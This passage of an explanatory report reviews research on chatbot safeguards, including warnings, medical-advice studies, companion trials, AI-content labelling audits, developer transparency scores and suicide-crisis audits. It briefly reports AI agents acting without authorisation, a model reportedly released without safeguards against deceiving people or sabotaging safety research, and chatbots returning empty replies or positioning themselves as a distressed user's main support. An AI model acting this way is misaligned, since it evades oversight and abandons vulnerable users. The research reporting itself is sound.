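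Break reminders raise similar questions. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists pauses that designers have tried in other apps, such as a short breathing animation before the app opens or having to rotate the phone three times. These pauses force the user to stop, while a break reminder only suggests stopping. They also come before the user starts, so their results may not apply to someone in the middle of an emotional conversation. A reminder that appears every three hours might never appear for a teenager who chats for twenty minutes at a time, ten times a day.

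### Warnings that the chatbot can be wrong

Researchers have tested warnings about errors more directly, because they can give people bad advice on purpose and see who follows it. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other, and could switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. They switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no warning.

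The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of switching. The students were also sceptical to begin with, giving the advice about half as much weight as people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so the warning had little excess trust to remove. A warning might do more for people who trust chatbots too much.

A useful warning should make people reject bad advice without also making them reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested for this with 400 American adults. Participants answered difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from the model GPT-4o and answered again. For some of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Bo and colleagues looked at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer and calculated:

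appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

The ratio is the share of good advice people follow divided by the share of bad advice they follow. If they follow 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means they can't tell good advice from bad. The disclaimer raised the ratio on the logic questions but not on the bean task. Two more elaborate methods, highlighting the words the model was unsure of and hiding its final answer, didn't significantly raise the ratio on either task, and tended to make people reject good advice along with bad.

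None of the three methods significantly improved people's final scores. Participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with the model's advice, half of which was wrong by design. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time, as people learn to ignore repeated warnings. Their experiment took about ten minutes, so it couldn't test this.

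*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments of this kind and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning may make users doubt an answer without protecting them, because checking takes effort and they may not spot the error. Citing sources makes checking easier and has reduced reliance on wrong answers. Describing where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Explanations, however, can make people rely more on an answer whether it is right or wrong.

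Users need help recognizing medical errors. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated 15 short medical conversations. When the chatbot gave inaccurate advice about chest pain, 27% agreed that the advice was accurate and 31% were neutral. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The evidence about disclaimers is weak because the conversations also differed in other ways and the researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was accurate.

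Even extensive training may not be enough to protect people from chatbot errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the result gives little reason to expect much from a one-sentence warning under a reply. Chatbots now rarely include even that. According to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, a study of health questions and medical images found that about 1% of answers from 2025 models said that the chatbot wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

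### Good medical answers, poor decisions

Members of the public can also make mistakes when using a model that can give the right answer on its own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants played the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

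The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

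About 26 percentage points were therefore lost during the conversation, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those participants added more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which details matter, but the chatbot conversations often left important details out. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

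Participants then struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from those suggestions.

People using a chatbot did no better than a control group using what they had at home. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding how urgently someone needed care, which people with a chatbot got right in at most 44.2% of cases. The models alone got this right in 56.3% of cases, much less often than they named relevant conditions.

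*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple way to express such results. The paper is about people who use AI to cause harm, but the method works equally well here. It requires testing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. The uplift is the score of people with the AI divided by the score of people alone, and a figure above 1 means that the AI helped. The odds that Bean and colleagues report imply that slightly under half of the control group's answers named a relevant condition, which makes the uplift about 0.7. A developer who tested only the model would have seen scores above 90% and missed that people using the model did worse than people without it.

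Cheaper tests didn't reveal the problem either. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models, and so were the results when another AI model played the patient and named the conditions.

The study's participants were paid £2.25 and weren't ill, so they may have put in less effort than someone with real chest pain, though real patients may also be too frightened to describe their symptoms clearly. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Current chatbots may ask better questions and state their conclusions more plainly, which would address both points where information was lost. The 34.5% is therefore weak evidence of what would happen now. There is still reason to test with real users, because their conversations with a more capable model won't necessarily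 go better.

More recent tests have mostly examined the chatbot's responses. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the cases that doctors would treat as emergencies, the chatbot recommended a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, if the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. No patients took part, so the test doesn't show how many people would have stayed at home.

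The same paper argues that most medical tests of models begin too late, after somebody has turned a patient's vague worries into a clear case description. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans. Such tests would catch more of the failures that Bean and colleagues saw, but not those in which a patient receives good advice and ignores it.

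### Weeks of conversation

Attachment and loneliness take longer to develop than a wrong diagnosis, so researchers have run trials lasting several weeks. The most informative trial is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user. They randomly assigned participants to a version and to discussing either personal matters or politics.

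The warmer versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. By contrast, people's sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, grew over the month and was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. They had all signed up to talk to an AI, so mistaking it for a person doesn't explain their attachment.

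Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. Ratings fluctuate from week to week, so some participants probably showed the pattern by chance, and the comparison between versions is more reliable than the total. The pattern is also much milder than a clinical addiction.

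After four weeks, people who used the warm version of the chatbot did not measurably differ in emotional health from those who used the cold version (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05). People who discussed personal matters ended up 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics. This may reflect a missed benefit more than harm, because they did no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once. However, Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the one-session and four-week studies.

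Other trials found a similarly small average effect or couldn't isolate one. The Replika trial compared chatting with playing word games for 21 days among 183 people and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT that compared text with two styles of voice, and personal with impersonal tasks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that the trial's participants were slightly less lonely at the end but spent less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

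Participants in that trial who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. They chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more, so this result does not establish that chatbots cause loneliness, although news reports often treat such findings as evidence that they do. A trial of usage limits would have to assign the amount of use at random. It would also help to evaluate the two-hour daily default in Adam's Law.

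A chatbot can also do some good. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested an app that guides people through a structured conversation of about 20 minutes, in which they re-examine their beliefs about the relationship. It reports a sustained fall in users' distress compared with that of people who only filled in the questionnaires. The study had no group that did something else for 20 minutes, such as writing about the breakup, so it's hard to know how much of the benefit came from the chatbot. Still, a finding about an open-ended companion shouldn't be applied to every product that discusses feelings.

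The part of these trials closest to the subject of delusions is Kirk and colleagues' questions about AI consciousness. After four weeks, people's belief that AI systems are really conscious was about 5 points higher with a warm version of the chatbot than with a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect. Thinking that an AI might be conscious is not a delusion, and most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious. But the result shows that a chatbot's manner can gradually change what people believe about it, even when they know it is an AI.

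### Rare and severe harm

A trial that finds no average harm can easily miss a danger to a few people. If 20 in 100,000 users come to serious harm each year, as in the earlier example, researchers should expect about 0.03 cases among 2,028 people over four weeks, so they would almost certainly see none. But even if they saw none, by a standard statistical rule the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 2,028 over the four weeks. That is nearly 2% a year, or about 100 times the risk in the example.

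Questionnaire averages can also miss harm to a small share of users. If a chatbot worsened the scores of one user in 100 by one standard deviation (SD) and didn't affect anyone else's, the average would change by 0.01 SD, well within the margin of error in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The people most at risk also differ from typical volunteers. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, monitored their welfare and limited them to about three and a half hours of conversation in total. The Reddit user who lost a companion had been talking to it for more than a year, during a period of isolation and stress. Trials could recruit people with depression or a history of psychosis, under clinical supervision. Researchers could not ethically assign them a chatbot they expected to cause harm, but could compare the ordinary product with a version that has an additional safeguard.

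## Checks on whether promised transparency is delivered

In an experiment, researchers make sure participants see the warning. Nobody does this for users of a social network or readers of a company's safety report, so outsiders have to check whether the promised information is there. Since 2025, academics, journalists and nonprofits have counted how many AI-made posts carry a label and scored how much AI developers tell the public.

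### How a hidden mark becomes a visible label

An AI label on a post often starts as a provenance signal that the image generator attaches when it makes the picture. Some generators write the signal into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture. A widely used format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Other signals are watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, which change the picture too slightly for a viewer to see. When somebody uploads the file, the platform's software checks for signals it can read, and if it finds one, the platform can add a notice such as "AI info" to the post.

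The signal or the label can go missing at several points:

- The generator may not attach a signal. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from March 2026, found that Meta didn't seem to add C2PA metadata to pictures from its own generator, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.
- The signal may disappear before the upload. A screenshot leaves the metadata behind, and people who want to deceive can often remove it deliberately.
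- The platform may ignore the signal. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, said in Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content C2PA metadata* that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.
- The label may appear where few people look. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away.

### What viewers find on four platforms

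Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't bind platforms. But an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public security and health, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. *Drowning in AI Slop*, a paper by Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues published in September 2026, examined how four of these platforms label AI content.

At the end of August, they opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and searched each platform for 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", covered subjects where deception could harm the public. The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", were about AI itself. After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 posts with an image or video.

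Three of the researchers then inspected a random sample of 500 of these posts, and at least two of them judged each post. They counted a post as a deepfake if it realistically showed something that exists or plausibly could, and a viewer with little digital experience might take it for real. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them from the searches on risky subjects. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried the platform's AI label.

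That count appears to include labels that creators switched on themselves, so the platforms may have caught fewer than 14 on their own. The sample is also small. If the 43 were a random sample of such deepfakes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Labels were much more common on deepfakes from the AI keyword searches, probably in part because people who advertise their use of AI have little reason to hide it.

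Among the deepfakes with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views and the mean was 8 million. Two to four weeks after the researchers collected the posts, only four of the deepfakes had disappeared, two of which had carried labels.

The researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes, because they required clear visual signs of AI. Five posts that they couldn't identify as AI-made carried an AI label. So the true coverage could be higher or lower than 33%, depending on how often platforms label the fakes that experts miss.

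### Test uploads and earlier audits

Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested whether platforms detect intact signals. On September 21, they asked ten popular AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street, which gave them 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Two of the files, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark. If those files are excluded, the platforms labelled 34 of the remaining 52 uploads, or 65%.

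Labelling varied greatly by tool. All four platforms labelled everything they received from Google's Gemini. X labelled every file from four of the tools, including its sister product Grok, and none from the other six. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried C2PA metadata, which TikTok says it reads.

When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its label into the downloaded file. A picture that Instagram labels correctly may therefore lose its metadata when a user saves it and posts it elsewhere.

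Earlier audits used different methods. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, uploaded its own AI-made images and videos to five platforms and did so again five months later.

| Audit | What the auditors checked | Share with a label |
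|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI content in search results | TikTok about 50%, Instagram 23% |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads | 33% overall |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 AI-made files | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes on risky subjects | 33% overall |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

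These figures don't form a trend. Upload tests show whether a platform can read an intact signal, while searches also turn up posts whose makers removed it. Stanusch and colleagues looked at all kinds of AI content and counted disclosures in TikTok captions and hashtags, but Rijsbosch and colleagues left such disclosures out of the 33%. Their figure for Instagram comes from only 13 posts, three of them labelled.

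Even the upload tests used different samples, which makes their results hard to compare. Instagram's labelling rate of 14% in Indicator's audit came from 105 images made with three companies' tools, while its rate of 82% six months later came from 17 files made with ten tools. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March. In September, YouTube missed the only OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded, but one file can't show that its detection got worse. Indicator's two audits are safer to compare, and every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October.

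### From coverage to effect

A label's average effect depends on how often it appears as well as how well it works. In the experiment with a fictional official's confession, a specific warning removed about 63% of a deepfake's influence on viewers. If 33% of deepfakes carried a label that worked equally well, the average reduction across all deepfakes would be:

0.33 × 0.63 ≈ 0.21, or about 21%

Of the 79% that remains, 67 percentage points come from deepfakes with no label, and 12 from the influence that survives the warning. The calculation makes four main assumptions:

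- **Viewers notice every label.** This makes 21% too high. On Instagram, only 60% of the AI labels in the full sample were visible without opening the description. If that were true everywhere and nobody opened descriptions, the reduction would be about 12%.
- **A small label works like a full warning.** This also makes the figure too high. The warning in the experiment was explicit and came before the video, whereas a label beside a post may say only "AI info".
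- **Labelled and unlabelled deepfakes get equal views.** This could be wrong in either direction. If unlabelled deepfakes get twice as many views each, the reduction falls to 12%, and if labelled ones do, it rises to 31%. The average view count was 50 times the median, so a few viral posts could decide the result.
- **Unlabelled deepfakes gain no credibility.** If people trust a post more because it has no label, 21% is too high. The German experiment with Instagram users found no clear increase in belief in unlabelled AI images, so this error is probably small.

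The small sample adds more uncertainty. Using 20% and 48% for coverage instead of 33% gives reductions of about 13% and 30%. The 21% figure is more likely to be too high than too low. It refers to what viewers believe, not to how many lose money or change their vote. If platforms labelled deepfakes in real feeds as often as they labelled the test uploads, the same calculation would give 38%.

### Detection tools and platforms' own figures

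Somebody who doubts a picture could also check it with a detection tool from the company whose generator made it. California's AI Transparency Act has required large providers to offer one since August 2, 2026. Ten days later, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on its check of 13 companies with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a tool that identified all the images from its company's own generator. A detector that misses its own company's images could falsely reassure a scam victim.

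Some of the missing tools may have appeared since then, but customers can't sue over any that are still missing. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that only state authorities can enforce the act, and that further duties, including some for large online platforms, will follow in 2027 and 2028.

Platforms publish little about how many AI posts they label. The Digital Services Act requires them to report their moderation decisions to a public database. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, searched that database for decisions about synthetic media. Platforms reported about 153 million such decisions between September 2023 and April 2026. Of these, 130 million removed content, 19 million made posts less visible, and only 1.4 million added labels.

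These numbers don't establish that platforms remove most harmful fakes instead of labelling them. Facebook alone accounts for 118 million of the reports, and Sekwenz warns that they don't show whether a platform acted because the content was synthetic. Platforms may also add many labels without reporting them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that, of the four platforms they studied, only Instagram and X seemed to use the database's category for synthetic media. The database therefore can't show what share of AI content platforms label or remove.

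### What AI developers disclose

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Much of this fall could come from changes to the index. Fifty-five questions were new, only nine had stayed the same, and several others were stricter. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But some companies did withdraw information, including AI21 Labs, which stopped disclosing how much energy it had used to train its model.

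For consumers, the answers to individual questions are more useful than the averages. All 13 companies said which uses they prohibit, but only four published risk test results when they released their main model, and only three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. None gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat the safeguard tests. Companies also disclosed little about how people used their products or what happened as a result.

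Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks, while ordinary users can do less with that information. This explanation fits the economic theory of disclosure. The difference in scores means people have the least information about many of the products they use at home.

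The index measures whether information is public, not whether it is accurate or the product is safe. It also leaves out some consumer harms. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI discloses significantly more about mental health effects after release than Anthropic does, but the index has no question about this, so OpenAI gets no credit for it.

Companies under the same legal duty disclose very different amounts. Shen and colleagues report that when California's law on training data took effect, Anthropic posted the most detailed account, OpenAI gave a short, general description, and Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Outside evaluations are also hard to judge. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining much about their methods.

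### Promises about catastrophic risks

Many of the largest developers also publish safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

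The scores compare new policies with the demanding standards of mature industries, and they cover what companies wrote, not what they did. The wording still matters because outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if it is specific enough for them to tell whether it was kept. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

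Readers would learn little about scams, false health claims or suicidal users even from a perfect score. Some developers voluntarily publish test results on self-harm and emotional reliance in system cards, but the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to publish and follow concern catastrophes. Harmful manipulation is a partial exception, which Google added to its framework after the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed it as a risk. Wan and colleagues see this as a sign that the code influences what companies disclose.

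### Whether anyone checks compliance

If a company publishes its promises, outsiders can accuse it of breaking them. In February 2026, the watchdog the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law, SB 53, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in this category but apparently released it without those safeguards. OpenAI said that the watchdog had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It had tried to clarify the wording in the new model's safety report.

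The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk category. But if a company can decide what an unclear promise means when it releases the model, the promise does little to constrain the company. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

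The public can check even less under the EU's code. Companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing the information. Companies that had signed the code, fully or in part, scored 11 points higher on the transparency index than those that hadn't, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too recent to have caused the difference. More open companies may have been more willing to sign.

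SB 243 deals directly with harm from chatbots, but it has produced little official data because companies' annual reports to the state don't start until July 2027 (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Until then, the most useful check is to compare a company's published suicide protocol with what its chatbot does. A parent could confirm in a few minutes that the protocol exists, but testing whether the chatbot follows it takes many conversations.

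### Changes after outsiders looked

Some safeguards improved after auditors publicised their faults. Stanusch and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the app, not on its website. By August 2026, the website showed them too. Google also applied C2PA metadata more consistently in Indicator's second audit than in the first. These were changes to the safeguards themselves, not only to what the companies said about them. However, neither company is known to have acted because of an audit, and new laws were approaching at the time.

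YouTube's use of labels also rose sharply for videos uploaded from July 2026, soon after it introduced a new internal detection system in May. The system might be catching fakes that have lost their metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues didn't know how many videos in their full sample were AI-made, so an increase in AI uploads could also have contributed.

Scoring companies on transparency can also make them disclose more. In 2024, companies that took part in the transparency index published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. The 2025 edition led some to describe for the first time how they protect their models from theft. But the prospect of a low score evidently doesn't make every company cooperate, since only seven submitted their own reports in 2025, half as many as the year before.

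Serious incidents put more pressure on companies than scores do. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into a hack involving OpenAI, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed more incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. These disclosures concern companies losing control of their systems, and came after the harm or near miss.

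## Audits of how chatbots respond to users at risk

Testing whether a chatbot follows its published suicide protocol takes many conversations. Several research teams have run such tests since 2025, some with tens of thousands of conversations. They can't ask suicidal people to test a product that might respond badly, so a researcher or a program plays the person in distress. These audits are the best outside evidence on whether a safeguard appears when a user is in crisis and whether it lasts beyond the first reply.

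### How researchers simulate a user in crisis

In the simplest design, a person types prepared messages into the chatbot and saves the answers. Some teams automate this with a fixed script, so that every chatbot receives the same words, but the script can't be adapted to a surprising reply. Most of the largest audits instead give an AI model a character to play, with an age, a history and facts to reveal gradually. The model writes its own messages, which makes the conversation more natural, but the simulated user may then behave rather differently with each chatbot.

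Clinicians usually help write a rubric, a list of things a good reply should do or avoid. An audit can include 50,000 conversations, too many for people to score by hand, so an AI judge applies the rubric. Careful teams compare a sample of its scores with clinicians' scores. They often report the agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested their judges more thoroughly than most. A panel of three AI models agreed with individual clinicians on whether a reply met specific criteria at a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. But when clinicians labelled every reply in a conversation separately, their agreement fell to about 0.03, so Rein and colleagues dropped that measure. An audit can therefore establish fairly reliably whether a particular reply met the rubric's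 criteria, but it is much harder to identify when a conversation started to go wrong.

### What happens after the user says no

People in a suicidal crisis often turn down help. When search engines show crisis line details to people searching about suicide, only a minority call, and those with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) cite this research in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* as their reason for testing how chatbots respond to a refusal.

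Researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with one of 15 statements, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. Once the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined it with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then talked about medieval history for another ten messages so the researchers could see whether the chatbot would return to the referral unprompted.

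The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these replies named a specific resource. They differed widely in whether they repeated the recommendation after the user refused it. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help again after 9.94 of the user's ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so after 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

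The number of refusals is only part of the picture, as these five chatbots show.

| Chatbot | Replies to refusals that urged outside help | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
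| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept referring the user to outside help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time, but it rarely mentioned outside help again until the subject changed, at which point it usually did. Ranking models only by how persistently they repeat the referral would put these two at opposite ends, and it isn't obvious which would be better for a suicidal person.

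Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the first refusal by promising to stay with the user and asking about safety. Nepal and colleagues object to the promise, though many people would find it kind, because suicide prevention courses teach laypeople to connect the person with help and not become their main support.

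The seriousness of the disclosure made less difference than the choice of chatbot. Chatbots kept giving referrals through an average of 4.27 refusals when users announced an intention to die, compared with 3.01 when users expressed a passive wish to be dead.

Nepal and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer one persisted less with referrals in every case. The differences were tiny for both Claude lines because they were already close to zero. The large changes were in OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Luna kept up its referrals through all ten refusals in 66% of conversations, while its successor, GPT-6 Luna, did so in 21%. The data can't show why. OpenAI might have decided that repetition annoys people, or the change might be a side effect of training for something else.

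Nobody knows how persistently a chatbot should urge a user to seek help. Giving up after one refusal is hard to defend, but a user who hears about the same hotline ten times may close the app. Asking why the user doesn't want help is probably better than either, yet only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help did so. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will, and repeating the number does not address that fear.

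### Missing pieces in otherwise safe replies

Rein and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for smaller omissions. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and decided what a good final reply to each should contain. The median model of the 25 tested met 71% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88%. The models nearly always avoided harmful content and moralising, but they were much worse at calming the situation down, where the median model met 46% of the criteria.

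In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the resources or safety steps that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with such omissions and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. If that sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis (35.3% × 5.5%). Generic or incomplete guidance was the more common fault.

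The scoring rule also matters because it counted only the final reply. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in this group, the model had mentioned a way to get help earlier but left it out of that reply. A real user might remember the earlier message, or might not scroll back to it.

One model sometimes returned no text. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Each empty response would pass a test that only checks whether a model avoids harmful content. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful, because it abandons them when they have asked for support.

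There is no agreed standard to settle such disputes. Saltz and Leibowicz, whose primer accompanied a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal crises, list the appropriate response to a crisis as one of the points on which the industry hasn't agreed. Clinicians can't predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide, and chatbots usually know nothing about a user's past attempts, which are among the strongest predictors. A rubric therefore reflects one group of experts' view of good practice. It is a reasonable guide, but researchers haven't shown that chatbots with higher scores prevent more deaths.

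### What an instruction about teenagers changed

Most audits compare products, but *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measured the effect of a safeguard. The study ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. About half of the conversations used an additional system prompt that stated the user's age group and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, and refuse harmful requests. Everything else stayed the same, so the prompt very likely caused any large difference.

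Twelve clinicians helped design the evaluation, which had 106 basic scenarios and 22 safety criteria. Each scenario branched into several versions. For example, the teenager might accept a suggestion to tell a parent in one version and decline it in another.

| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
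| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The overall reduction is 18.4 percentage points, or about 42% of the starting rate. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the branches, so these figures don't mean that 43% of replies were unsafe. Many failures became partial successes. On emotional dependence, the share of partly adequate results rose from 42% to 67%, which implies that fully adequate ones rose only from about 4% to 18%.

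Even so, the safeguard had an unusually clear effect on the product's behaviour, and a company can add a paragraph of instructions in an afternoon. Whether it would reduce the number of teenagers who become dependent on chatbots remains untested here. Because the prompt combined the user's age with a list of instructions, the result also can't show the effect of including the age alone.

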